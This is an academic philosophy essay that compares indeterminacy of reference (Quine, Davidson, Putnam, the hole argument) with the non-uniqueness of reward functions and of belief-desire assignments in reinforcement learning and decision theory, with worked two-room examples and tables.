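"The water is at 0 degrees Celsius" and "the water is at 32 degrees Fahrenheit" are both true, but "'Asa' refers to Asa" and "'Asa' refers to Beth" seem to contradict each other. Ernest Lepore and Kirk Ludwig raise this kind of objection against Davidson. Davidson's interpreter begins by looking for conditions under which a speaker holds a sentence true, and there are always several. For example, a speaker might accept a sentence whenever a rabbit is near, and so also whenever light from a rabbit reaches her eyes. The interpreter knows that a rabbit is not the same thing as light, so to the interpreter the evidence seems too weak to show what the speaker means.

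*Measuring the Mental* (Rogonyan, 2016) reports and defends Davidson's answer. Davidson held that rival interpretations are no more incompatible than measurements of weight in pounds and in kilograms. In his example, one scheme interprets "Wilt is tall" in terms of things and the other in terms of their shadows, which serve as proxies (assuming that everything has exactly one shadow). Davidson thought the same fact makes the sentence true on either scheme. He suggested adding subscripts to the words to show which scheme is in use.

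The subscripts do remove the contradiction. "The water is at 0" and "the water is at 32" contradict each other until we add the units. Similarly, if "refers" is always relative to an unstated scheme, "Asa" can refer to Asa on one scheme and to Beth on another, and both statements can be true.

But this answer requires us to accept that reference is like the number on a thermometer, not the temperature. Switching reference schemes changes what a name refers to but not the conditions under which sentences are true, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the number but not the temperature. Davidson accepted this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* describes him as treating different reference schemes as "mere notational variance" and meaning as whatever stays the same between them. Someone who believes that "London" is connected with London in a way that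 it isn't connected with Everest will reply that this treats the disputed connection as an artefact. The comparison with temperature explains how Davidson's view could be true, but it is not an argument against theirs.

Ludwig also objects that interpretation does not work like measurement. Measurement leaves a choice of scale because numbers have more structure than temperatures do. The number 0 is special, for instance, but the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales do not need a special temperature to match it, so we can assign 0 to whichever temperature we like. For interpretation to work in the same way, the interpreter's language would have to draw distinctions that the speaker's language can't. That cannot be true in general, because the speaker may speak the interpreter's own language.

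Rogonyan replies that Ludwig compares the wrong things. On this view, the counterpart of a temperature is a single belief, not a language, and one language can contain many sentences that describe the same belief. This seems right, but it gives no independent way to tell whether two sentences describe one belief or two. Tim Crane raised a similar worry. He pointed out that believing there is no beer and wanting some beer are different states, whereas 2.2 pounds and 1 kilogram are the same weight of sugar. Rogonyan answers that Davidson was talking about two descriptions of one state, but we still need some way to tell whether two descriptions are of the same state before we can call them equivalent.

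Ludwig's objection does not apply to rewards. A reward function gives a number to each of the four steps in the two rooms. Even a full ranking of all policies determines only which action is better in each room and the ratio between the two rooms' gaps between the better and worse action. The numbers therefore have more structure than the preferences they represent, so the comparison with temperature may succeed for rewards even if it fails for language.

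### Whether there is anything for the schemes to describe

Ian Hacking, William Child and Piers Rawling have all doubted that the indeterminacy of meaning is as superficial as a change of scale. As Ludwig presents Rawling's argument, two successful interpretations may disagree about which of a speaker's physical states are beliefs. One may treat a state as a belief while the other treats it as a desire or gives it no content. Pounds and kilograms describe the same weight, but these interpretations would have no agreed set of beliefs to describe.

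This is awkward for Davidson because his interpreters follow a principle of charity, which requires them to find a speaker's beliefs mostly true. The principle seems to presuppose a fact about what those beliefs are. Ludwig suggests that Davidson could apply it to each interpretation separately, so that most of the beliefs attributed under each one must come out true. That would save the principle, but Ludwig grants that it would make beliefs look like devices for predicting behaviour.

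Davidson recognised a form of indeterminacy that goes beyond reference. Rogonyan's example is someone who calls things green when others call them blue. She may be wrong about the colours or use the words differently, and perhaps nothing settles which. "That is green" would then be true on one interpretation and false on the other. *On the nature of meaning and its indeterminacy* argues that this indeterminacy also has a counterpart in measurement. "It is 30 degrees outside" might be an example, since on a hot day it is true in Celsius and false in Fahrenheit. Davidson again held that the two interpretations assign the speaker different languages, and added that each compensates for the difference elsewhere in its account of what she thinks.

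Rawling's argument is a good reason not to treat every kind of indeterminacy as a choice of notation. It is weaker when applied to proxy functions, because switching between proxy schemes changes neither which sentences a speaker holds true nor when those sentences are true. Similarly, scaling or shaping a reward function doesn't change which of an agent's actions are mistakes or which mistakes are worse.

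### The price of inscrutability

Williams argues in *The Price of Inscrutability* that even the indeterminacy of reference damages reasoning. He gives little weight to the complaint that the thesis is incredible, because other serious philosophical theories are too. He also thinks its defenders can keep ordinary talk of reference by introducing a thin notion on which "'London' refers to London" is trivially true, and denying only that some more substantial relation connects the word with the city.

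Suppose one proxy scheme makes "Billy" refer to the Taj Mahal and another makes it refer to the Great Wall of China. A combined scheme could use the first for words spoken this morning and the second for words spoken this afternoon. At any moment, the combined scheme matches a scheme that gets every sentence right, so it gets every sentence right too. If fitting whole sentences is all that matters, nothing rules out the combined scheme, so there is no fact about whether "Billy" has kept the same reference since this morning. Williams calls this extreme indexical inscrutability, because it allows that any name might behave like "I" or "now", whose reference changes with the context.

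His argument against inscrutability then runs as follows:

1. Some arguments are definitely good ones, such as "Annie is female; Jen is female; so Annie and Jen are female".
2. An argument is good in this way only if its words keep the same extensions from beginning to end.
3. If reference is inscrutable, there is no fact about whether they do.
4. So reference is not inscrutable.

The second step is the disputable one. We normally insist on stable meanings because a change of meaning can lead from truths to a falsehood, as in "Banks hold money; the river has banks; so the river has something that holds money". The combined scheme never does this, since each sentence in the argument about Annie and Jen keeps its ordinary truth value. A defender of the notation view can say that a shift in reference is harmless if a shift in the predicates always cancels it. But the conclusion would then be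 safe because of this cancellation, not simply because the argument has a valid form. Williams finds this unacceptable because he holds that good reasoning depends on the form.

His objection affects only the extreme thesis that a name could refer to anything at all. Someone who thinks "rabbit" is indeterminate between rabbits and undetached rabbit parts must accept some constraint that rules out the Taj Mahal as a referent, such as Lewis's preference for natural referents. The same constraint might also rule out schemes that switch at noon.

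Combining equivalent rewards in the same way gives a different result. Suppose an agent uses the shaped reward whenever it is in Left and the original reward whenever it is in Right. It earns 6 for moving to Right, 1 for staying there, and nothing for the other two steps. This is the original reward plus the one-way bonus of 5 from the earlier example, so it is best to shuttle between the rooms for ever, which is a different goal from the one the original and shaped rewards share.

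Shaping preserves optimal policies only if the agent loses the same potential on leaving a room that it gained on entering. Jenner and colleagues note that the potentials can change over time, as long as the potential used when the agent enters a state is also used when it next leaves. So an observer of the two-room agent has evidence against some switches of notation, because an agent that made them would behave differently. An interpreter has no such evidence against Williams's combined scheme, so this objection is weaker against the notation view of rewards than against the notation view of words.

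### What harmlessness requires

The choice of a reward from a reward class is harmless if the rewards in the class don't differ in anything that anyone needs to know. The original and shaped rewards are equally good for predicting what the two-room agent will do in these rooms, but not for every purpose.

Suppose an owner can put the agent in either room and wants it to get as much reward as possible. Under the original reward the rooms are equally good, but under the shaped reward Left is better by 10. The owner can't tell which reward to use from the agent's behaviour inside the rooms. Rescaling a reward can also change an owner's decision. Suppose an owner has two robots and one battery, which would raise the first robot's total reward by 1 and the second's by 3. The second robot should get the battery. If the owner multiplies the first robot's rewards by 10, the first robot should get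 it instead, although both robots behave as before.

An engineer who edits the agent's program also needs to know which reward it contains. Suppose she changes only the reward for staying in Right, setting it to 0. If the program contains the original reward, the agent will shuttle between the rooms, because only moves from Left to Right are now rewarded. If it contains the shaped reward, the agent will go to Right and stay there, because leaving still has a reward of −10. A defender of the notation view can reply that these are two different changes, just as setting a thermostat to 20 makes a room comfortable in Celsius and freezing in Fahrenheit. That is true, but a thermostat usually has its units printed on it, while an observer who has only watched the agent cannot tell which reward function the program uses.

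## The view that the two kinds of change differ in structure

The third view holds that reward classes and proxy schemes are different kinds of case. The indeterminacy view and the notation view both treat them as the same kind, though they disagree about what follows when several descriptions fit equally well. A proxy function changes both what names refer to and what predicates apply to, so that the changes cancel. Potential shaping changes only the reward function and leaves the states, actions and transition probabilities alone. If shaping makes moving from Left to Right earn 6 instead of 1, "Left" and "Right" still refer to the same rooms.

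Philosophers of physics have argued over the similar question of whether a puzzle about spacetime is a special case of Putnam's argument about reference.

### The hole argument

Leibniz asked Newton's followers what would happen if East and West changed places throughout the universe. He thought nothing would change, because all the distances between bodies would stay the same. Newton's followers believed that space exists independently of the things in it, so they had to say that every body would be in a different place.

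The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hole Argument* (1999) explains the modern version. General relativity starts with a collection of events, each a point in space at a moment in time, and spreads fields over them to represent matter, distances and durations. The equations allow us to spread the fields differently within some region, called the hole, while leaving everything outside it unchanged. A galaxy that originally passed through an event E in the hole may miss E after the change. But the distances shift along with the matter, so a galaxy that was halfway between two others is still halfway between them, and no observation could reveal the difference.

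Anyone who thinks that events exist independently of the fields seems forced to say that these are two different situations. They must then accept that a complete description of everything outside the hole, together with the laws of physics, doesn't determine what happens inside. Einstein devised the argument in 1913, and John Earman and John Norton revived it in 1987 to attack the view that spacetime exists independently of its contents. We can avoid the problem by accepting what they called Leibniz Equivalence, the view that both ways of spreading the fields represent the same physical situation.

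### One situation or two

Robert Rynasiewicz and Chuang Liu argued in the 1990s that the hole argument is a special case of Putnam's paradox, since both rearrange things without detectable effect. Oliver Pooley disagreed in 2002 because Putnam's permutation reassigns both the referents of names and the extensions of predicates, while the hole argument reassigns only the extensions, so each name still refers to the same spacetime point. Cheng and Read endorse this reason in *The Hole Argument and Putnam's Paradox* (2026).

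Cheng and Read illustrate Putnam's side with four events. A and B are "spacelike separated", which means that not even light could get from one to the other. C and D are "timelike separated", which means that something slower than light could. Now suppose we swap the names, so that "A" refers to C, "B" to D, "C" to A and "D" to B, and also swap the pairs that the two predicates apply to. "A is spacelike separated from B" is still true, because it is now about C and D, and "spacelike separated" now applies to that pair. The events haven't changed, so we have described one situation in two ways.

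In the hole argument, two events p and q may be spacelike separated before the change and timelike separated after it, even though "p" and "q" still refer to the same events. The two descriptions contradict each other, so they appear to describe different situations. Liu tried to avoid this by treating each description as an interpretation of the theory's words. Cheng and Read reply that the sentences describing the two cases would still be incompatible, whereas Putnam's permutation never makes a true sentence false.

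Nobody seems to have applied Pooley's distinction to rewards, so this comparison is an inference. Shaping resembles the hole argument more than it resembles Putnam's permutation. The names of the rooms and actions keep their referents, and only the rewards change. "Moving from Left to Right earns 1" is true of the original reward and false of the shaped one, so the two cases also look like different situations.

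The hole argument and reward shaping also depend on special features of a theory, while Putnam's permutation works for any theory. The hole argument needs equations that still hold after we move the fields around, and shaping needs an agent that adds up rewards with a particular discount.

We can also construct an analogue of the hole argument for rewards, because potentials can change over time. Suppose the potential of Right is 10 at one moment and 0 at all others, and the potential of Left is always 0. An agent that stays in Right would originally have earned 1 at every step. It now earns 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 on the step that ends at that moment, 1 − 10 = −9 on the next step, and 1 at every other step. The extra 5 cancels the discounted loss of 10, so the best behaviour never changes. An observer who knew everything the agent does and all the other rewards still could not work out these two.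 Unlike the original hole argument, this does not threaten determinism, because no law is supposed to determine later rewards from earlier ones.

Pooley's distinction does not settle whether the original and shaped rewards are different goals. Someone who holds the notation view can accept a counterpart of Leibniz Equivalence and say the two rewards describe the same goal. A realist can say the goals differ, and has a stronger case than a believer in independent spacetime, because the difference between a 1 and a 6 might be visible in the agent's program. But this dispute is about whether an agent has a definite reward in addition to its preferences. It could arise even if everyone agreed on what every word refers to, which is a reason not to call it semantic indeterminacy.

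### Relabelling the rooms

Decision processes do have an exact counterpart of a proxy function, which is a relabelling. It renames the states throughout the process and carries everything else along. The technical term is isomorphism, which Narayanamurthy and Ravindran (2008), in *On the Hardness of Finding Symmetries in Markov Decision Processes*, define by two kinds of one-to-one mapping. One pairs each state s with a state f(s) in the new process. The others pair the actions available in s with the actions available in f(s), so that action a becomes g(a). The mappings must preserve the transition probabilities P and the rewards:

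P'(f(s), g(a), f(s')) = P(s, a, s')

R'(f(s), g(a), f(s')) = R(s, a, s').

(Their main definition uses rewards that depend only on the state and action, but the same idea works for rewards that also depend on the next state.) Every calculation in the old process then has a matching calculation in the new one with the same numbers, so Q'(f(s), g(a)) = Q(s, a). Shaping, in contrast, subtracts a state's potential from the value of every action in that state.

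In the two-room example, suppose Left has green walls and Right has red walls. Let f swap the rooms and leave "stay" and "move" as they are. "Left" now stands for the red room and "Right" for the green one. "Earns 1" was true of steps that end in the red room, so it is now true of those that end in the green room. "Is best" was true of moving in the green room and staying in the red one, so it is now true of moving in the red room and staying in the green one.

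The sentence "In Left, moving is best" is still true, because it is now about moving in the red room. The agent still goes to the red room, since we have only reinterpreted the words that describe it.

Now suppose we swap the rooms only in the reward. The names keep their usual referents, but a step earns 1 if it ends in Left and 0 otherwise. In Left, staying is worth 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and moving is worth 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. In Right, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1. The optimal policy is now to stay in Left and move from Right, the reverse of the original policy.

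The following table compares these changes with the shaped reward from the earlier example:

| Sentence | Original | Everything relabelled | Only the reward swapped | Reward shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Moving from Left leads to Right" | true | true | true | true |
| "Moving from Left to Right earns 1" | true | true | false (0) | false (6) |
| "Staying in Right earns 1" | true | true | false (0) | false (−4) |
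| "In Left, moving is best" | true | true | false | true |
| "In Right, staying is best" | true | true | false | true |

Relabelling preserves the truth value of every sentence, for the same reason that a proxy function does. Shaping preserves the truth values of sentences about which action is best, but not of sentences about rewards. It keeps the same actions best, where swapping the reward fails to, because of how discounted rewards add up and not because another change compensates for it.

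Researchers mostly use relabelling to find symmetries, which are relabellings that turn a process into itself. *Addressing imperfect symmetry* (2023) gives the example of a robot about to throw a ball. If a certain left-handed throw is best when the ball is in the robot's left hand, the mirrored throw is best in the mirrored state, so the robot does not need to learn both. *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023) uses a more general kind of mapping, which Ravindran and Barto introduced in 2001. This mapping can also merge several equivalent states into one without changing their optimal values.

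### What the theorems about rewards assume

The theorems about rewards compare different reward functions for the same states. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines its changes of reward over a given set of states, and Skalse and colleagues also keep the states, actions and transition probabilities fixed while they vary the reward. When we say that a step earns 1 under one reward and 6 under another, we assume that "Left" and "Right" stand for the same rooms in both cases.

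The labels matter even when the environment is symmetrical. Apart from the reward, nothing in the two-room process distinguishes Left from Right, so the tasks of getting to Right and getting to Left are isomorphic. But an owner who wants a robot in the red room doesn't want one that goes to the green room. According to *Sample Complexity of Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two states in a standard decision process with a separate entry for each state count as unrelated even if relabelling would show that they are equivalent.

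Quine questions the assumption that the labels refer to definite things, which is a reasonable one for engineers because they usually choose the labels themselves. The theorems therefore provide no evidence for or against the inscrutability of reference. Someone who thinks that no fact settles what "Left" refers to can still accept all of them, since they hold on every proxy scheme.

Quine's question does arise for an agent that has its own representation of its goal. Suppose its program uses the symbols A and B for the rooms and awards a score of 1 for ending in B. A camera outputs B when it detects red walls and A when it detects green ones. If we swap A and B everywhere, including in the camera's output, the agent still goes to the red room. If we swap them only in the camera's output, it settles in the green room, where the program records B at every step.

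This suggests that B stands for the red room because of its connection with the camera, as a causal theory of reference would imply. But given that connection, B could still stand for that particular room, any room with red walls, or red light reaching the camera. We could test some of these by painting the green room red. A proxy function would be harder to rule out. For example, B might stand for the whole universe except the red room, with every other symbol reinterpreted to match. Whatever we painted, the agent's behavior would fit both this interpretation and the original one.

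### Carrying a goal into a new model of the world

De Blanc (2011) points out in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that the question becomes practical when an agent replaces its model of the world. He imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and which defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model that has no clearly defined atoms, it has to work out what its goal now means. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, because the agent's ontology is its model of what exists.

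Defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same when the model changes, would avoid such a crisis. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent usually care about the world, not the signals the agent receives. He instead looks for a mapping from states of the new model to states of the old one, so that each new state can be given a score based on the old ones.

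He requires the mapping to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models are isomorphic, the mapping should be an isomorphism; otherwise it should be as close to one as possible. This means that if we translate a state into the other model, predict the result of an action there, and translate back, we should get nearly the same result as the first model's own prediction. The two models should also predict nearly the same sensory inputs.

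In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five positions. No one-to-one relabelling is possible, so de Blanc used a computer search to find a good approximate mapping. The best result in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position almost equally between the two old middle positions. The right-hand end therefore gets a score of 1 and every other position gets 0, as most people would expect. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models.

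The method works here partly because de Blanc treats the agent's possible inputs and outputs as fixed properties of its body. The agent can see when it is at either end of the corridor, and the commands for moving left and right stay the same. This gives the search a basis for not matching the corridor with its mirror image.

Without such help, the structure of the models may not determine what the goal refers to, as the two-room example shows. Suppose the agent replaces A and B with new symbols, 1 and 2, and both models correctly predict the effects of staying and moving. If the rooms look different, only one way of matching the symbols gives the right predictions about the camera. But if the rooms look the same, we can match B with either 1 or 2. Both matchings meet de Blanc's criterion perfectly, though one of them would send the agent to the wrong room.

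### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, a post on the same difficulty, Wentworth argues that what people value is mostly a function of latent variables, which they infer instead of observing directly, such as trees and other people's feelings. Someone who wants her friends to be happy would not be satisfied if they only looked happy to her. But "happy" belongs to her model of the world, and an AI system that tries to help her may use a different model. The pointers problem is to say what her variables correspond to in the world or in the other model, and what it means for them to correspond.

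Sometimes a variable may correspond to nothing. If someone wants ghosts to be happy and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what would count as giving her what she wants. Wentworth thinks other cases are more promising. Trees form a pattern that even an alien could recognise, because examining one tree reveals something about others. But he doesn't have a general account of when a variable corresponds to something, or to what.

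An AI system that uses the person's model may therefore make bad predictions, but her values may not be defined in a better model. Her choices give limited help because they depend on her estimates of the variables, not their true values. They may also reveal nothing about how much she values the happiness of people she can never affect.

The pointers problem only partly overlaps with Quine's question. In the ghost example, a word has no suitable referent, whereas Quine's proxy functions supply too many. The difference between two proxy schemes never affects what happens, but the difference between being happy and looking happy can, since an AI system could produce smiles without happiness. The tree example is closer to Quine, because a useful pattern in the world might not settle whether a word refers to trees or to undetached tree parts. For someone who wants help from an AI system, rival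 interpretations that lead to different results are the more urgent problem.

### Whether only structure matters

A structuralist can object that the difference between relabelling and shaping is superficial. Proxy functions preserve the structure of a theory, and shaping preserves the structure of an agent's preferences. If only structure matters, both changes preserve everything important. Kemp quotes Quine's slogan "Save the structure and you save all" and calls the resulting position global structuralism. This position does not imply that only structures exist. Quine still believed in rabbits and electrons, but held that our evidence for them would support their proxies equally well.

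James Weatherall proposed a structuralist answer to the hole argument in 2018. As Cheng and Read explain it, he held that we should compare the two descriptions only by a mapping under which their fields match. That mapping pairs E with the event that the galaxy passes through in the second description, so we couldn't say that the galaxy passes through E in one description and misses it in the other.

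This answer does not apply to shaping, because no such mapping exists. A relabelling can move rewards from one step to another but cannot change their values. The original rewards are all 0 or 1, while the shaped ones include 6 and −10. The two processes are therefore not isomorphic, and shaping preserves less structure than either Putnam's permutation or the hole transformation.

The structuralist could say that the only relevant structure is the order in which the agent ranks its policies. Shaping preserves this order, but the theorem that proves this doesn't show that nothing else in the rewards matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the hole argument similarly shows that we need physical grounds, not just mathematics, to decide which parts of a theory are surplus. One such ground is that no observation depends on them. By this test, the extra detail in the rewards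 is surplus if we can observe only behaviour, but may not be if we can also inspect the program.

Structuralism about a decision process also leaves out a difference that people care about, since going to the red room and going to the green room have the same structure. The natural reply is to include more of the world, such as the colour of the walls or the owner's desk in the red room, so that the two rooms no longer have matching roles. This is a good reply, but anyone who gives it concedes that the process alone doesn't contain all the relevant structure. Cheng and Read similarly criticise Weatherall's later work with Clara Bradley, which rules out comparisons that go beyond the language of general relativity. They object that general relativity is not a complete theory of nature, and that physicists do not restrict themselves to its language.

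Quine's own structuralism avoids this criticism because it applies to our whole language. A proxy function can reinterpret "wall", "desk" and "owner" along with "Left" and "Right", and the sentence "moving from Left to Right earns 1" will still be true. Shaping makes that sentence false, so accepting Quine's structuralism gives no reason to treat shaping as a case of it.

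## Whether beliefs and rationality can be adjusted to offset a changed reward

Swapping the rooms in the reward alone reversed the two-room agent's best policy, but only because we assumed the agent knows what its actions do. Suppose it believes that "stay" leads to the other room and "move" keeps it where it is. If it wants to be in Left, it will move when it is in Left and stay when it is in Right. An agent that wants to be in Right and understands its actions does the same. The false belief offsets the change in the reward, much as reinterpreting a predicate can offset the reinterpretation of a name.

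This agent could soon discover its mistake, because it would expect to see Left but find itself in Right. Other cancellations are harder to detect. The theorems about reward classes exclude all such cancellations by assuming that the observer knows the agent's beliefs about its environment and the planner that turns its reward function into behaviour, but someone observing a person usually knows neither.

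### Beliefs that offset desires

When people choose between lotteries with stated probabilities, their choices determine a utility function except for its unit and zero point. But most choices come without stated probabilities. If Karla is waiting to hear about a job, an observer who knows only her preferences has to work out both how likely she thinks an offer is and how much she wants one.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a decision theory that gives both numbers to propositions such as "I get an offer". The desirability U of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities P. If A and B cannot both be true,

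U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, stated one theorem on when such numbers exist and another on how far a person's preferences fix them. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, sets out the second theorem in a form equivalent to this one. If P and U represent someone's preferences, P' and U' represent the same preferences exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

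P'(A) = P(A) × [cU(A) + d]

U'(A) = [aU(A) + b] / [cU(A) + d]

and three conditions hold:

- ad − bc is greater than 0.
- cU(T) + d = 1, where T is a proposition that must be true, such as "I get an offer or I don't".
- cU(A) + d is greater than 0 for every proposition A that could be true.

The second condition makes the new probabilities sum to 1, and the third keeps them positive. The first preserves the order of preference. If one proposition has desirability u and another has v, the difference between their new desirabilities is

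(ad − bc)(u − v) / [(cu + d)(cv + d)],

which has the same sign as u − v. When c is 0, only the unit and zero of desirability change. Any other c changes the probabilities too.

Suppose Karla gives an offer a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of 1, and no offer a probability of 0.5 and a desirability of −1. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. The table also divides each result into two equally likely cases:

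| Proposition | Probability | Desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An offer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| No offer | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| A good offer | 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.4375 | 0.86 |
| A poor offer | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.4 |
| A place on the waiting list | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −0.67 |
| A rejection | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.0625 | −6 |

In every row, probability times desirability is the same before and after the change. For an offer, the product is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 before and 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5 after. On the new assignment, Karla is more confident of an offer but wants it less.

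We can test this on a more complicated preference. Originally, "a good offer or a place on the waiting list" has a desirability of 0.5, the average of 1.5 and −0.5, so Karla is indifferent between that news and news of a poor offer. On the new assignment, a poor offer has a desirability of 0.4. The other proposition also has a desirability of (0.375 − 0.125) / 0.625 = 0.4, so she is still indifferent.

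If c is −0.5 instead, an offer has a probability of 0.25 and a desirability of 2, while no offer has a probability of 0.75 and a desirability of −0.67. So the same preferences fit a Karla who thinks an offer is three times as likely as no offer and a Karla who thinks it is a third as likely. Asking whether she would like to bet on getting an offer does not help, because "I bet on an offer" is another proposition, and it has the same place in her preference ranking under all these assignments.

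According to Broome, other theories fix beliefs more tightly than Jeffrey's because they assume that people have preferences between arbitrary gambles, including impossible ones, such as a gamble that gives fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. In Jeffrey's theory, each proposition keeps the probability that the person actually gives it, so there are fewer preferences to use as evidence.

### A trilemma for anyone who infers beliefs from choices

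In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson assume that there is a fact about what Karla believes, but argue that no existing theorem of this kind would let an interpreter work out what she believes from the physical facts. Each theorem has at least one of three problems: it leaves several conflicting interpretations open, it places conditions on preferences that no real person could satisfy, or it requires information that the physical facts do not provide.

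Jeffrey's theory allows conflicting interpretations of the same preferences. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson compare "it will snow in London and I will have a successful career" with the same sentence about Copenhagen. Karla may well think the second more likely, but her preferences fit either ranking. This also undermines Davidson's principle of charity, which applies to the sentences a speaker holds true. Suppose holding a sentence true means giving it a probability above 0.5. If one interpretation gives two sentences probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another reverses them, the interpreter does not know which sentence the principle applies to.

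Leonard Savage's theory fixes the probabilities, but it requires preferences about acts that have the same result whatever happens. Even a weaker version from 2018 needs two such acts. If Karla thinks a meteorite might kill everyone, she must have a preference about an act that has the same result whether everyone dies or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Nobody could offer her such an act, and she may have no attitude to it.

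James Joyce's solution is to add facts about which of two propositions a person is more confident in. These facts fix the probabilities, but they are among the ones the interpreter was trying to discover. Richard Bradley adds preferences between conditionals, such as "if it's chicken, there will be white wine" and "if it's beef, there will be beer". We can offer Karla a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, but the meal she picks will not show which conditional she would rather learn is true.

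Jeffrey's theory can also fix the probabilities, as Broome notes, if desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit. Any c other than 0 would then make some probability negative, so only the unit and zero of desirability can change. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the requirement as always having something one would like better, but that is too weak. Desirabilities could rise towards 2 without ever reaching it, while other probabilities still fit.

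They doubt that people have unbounded preferences, and find it implausible that having any beliefs would require them. They also mention the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble on ever larger prizes has infinite expected value. Some philosophers take the paradox to show that unbounded preferences are irrational. Broome answers that the gamble needs artificially chosen probabilities, which Jeffrey's theory does not allow. But he concedes that it is hard to say what unbounded preferences would be like. The escape is therefore consistent, but nobody has shown that it applies to ordinary people.

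### Planners that offset rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a similar exchange between reward and rationality. Let p(R) be the policy that a planner p produces from a reward function R, and suppose an observer knows exactly what someone would do in every state. Any pair of a planner and a reward function for which p(R) is that policy fits the evidence perfectly. For the two-room agent, these pairs all fit:

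| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| earns as much reward as possible | 1 for ending in Right |
| earns as little reward as possible | −1 for ending in Right |
| ignores rewards and follows the rule "in Left, move; in Right, stay" | 0 for every step |
| ignores rewards and follows the same rule | 1 for ending in Left |

The last planner produces the same behaviour from any reward function, so if we know nothing about the planner, we can't use the behaviour to rule out any reward. Random mistakes by the agent don't help either. The behaviour of a Boltzmann-rational agent depends on β times the gap between the values of its actions. If β can be negative, a β of −1 and a gap of −1 give the same probabilities as a β of 1 and a gap of 1.

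Someone who wants to help the agent has to know which pair is right. The agent is doing well if the first pair is right, but if the last one is, it fails at every step and would be better off with the door of Left locked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that quantifies the danger. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for a given reward. Whatever policy a helper chooses, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function. Since every reward function fits the agent's behaviour, the helper can't rule that one out.

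### Why simplicity may not pick out the right pair

An observer could prefer the simplest pair that fits, since a planner that exists only to produce one policy looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is actually very simple. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits can generate the person's policy, since we need only apply the planner to the reward. The pair therefore cannot be much simpler than the policy.
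2. Given a program for the policy, a few more lines give a planner that always outputs that policy, and a reward of 0. So this pair is close to the minimum.
3. Given any pair that fits, we can reverse the planner and the reward by adding two minus signs. The new pair has almost the same complexity.

A third kind of pair is also close to the minimum. Its planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, and its reward is 1 for doing what the person does and 0 for anything else. In the two rooms, this happens to be the original reward, because both correct steps end in Right. For a person, this reward would mean that she wants only to act as she does.

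The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has a one-character program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict it to languages in which operations such as adding a minus sign are short. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not favor the sensible pair either, because a planner that ignores rewards runs about as fast as the policy itself.

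Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but do not prove that the sensible pair is more complex than the others. They support the conjecture with evidence about human irrationality. For example, experiments on anchoring found that how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about which behaviour is rational, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions.

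Critics can reply that this shows only that the sensible pair is complex, whereas the conjecture requires it to be more complex than the shortest program for the person's behaviour. That program may represent her goals and plan how to reach them. The planner that ignores rewards would then contain the sensible pair plus a few extra lines, so it would be slightly longer than the pair.

The argument also seems to apply to physics. A theory in which the universe starts empty and the only law is that everything happens exactly as it does would fit all the data, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. A defender of the argument can answer that physicists mainly want to predict events. The corresponding task for a person is to predict her behaviour, and simplicity may be a good guide to that, but dividing the behaviour into goals and mistakes is a further task.

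The criticism leaves the conjecture open but is weaker against the reversed pair. Two minus signs make that pair slightly longer in most languages, but a difference of two characters would be a strange reason to conclude that someone loves her children rather than the opposite.

### What an observer has to assume

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. We cannot learn these assumptions from observation alone. A person may say that she ought to be exercising instead of watching television, but her words are part of her behaviour, and a planner that ignores rewards could produce them. Her words are evidence about her goals only if we assume that people tend to be sincere and to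 know what they want.

Later methods have built in assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a method that starts with a planner close to Boltzmann-rational and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who makes systematic mistakes. The 2025 and 2026 results on recovering rewards from noisy agents rely on the assumption that the agent tends towards higher reward, which rules out the reversed pair. The classifiers in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* chose from a fixed list of profiles, so they could not return a pair that was not on it. Success in such tests is evidence that the assumptions suit the agents tested, but not that behaviour would have been enough without them.

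Another approach is to look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which beats any hand Bob could have except four tens, but Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her goals in the two cases are opposites, but her beliefs also differ in a way that offsets this, so she calls in both.

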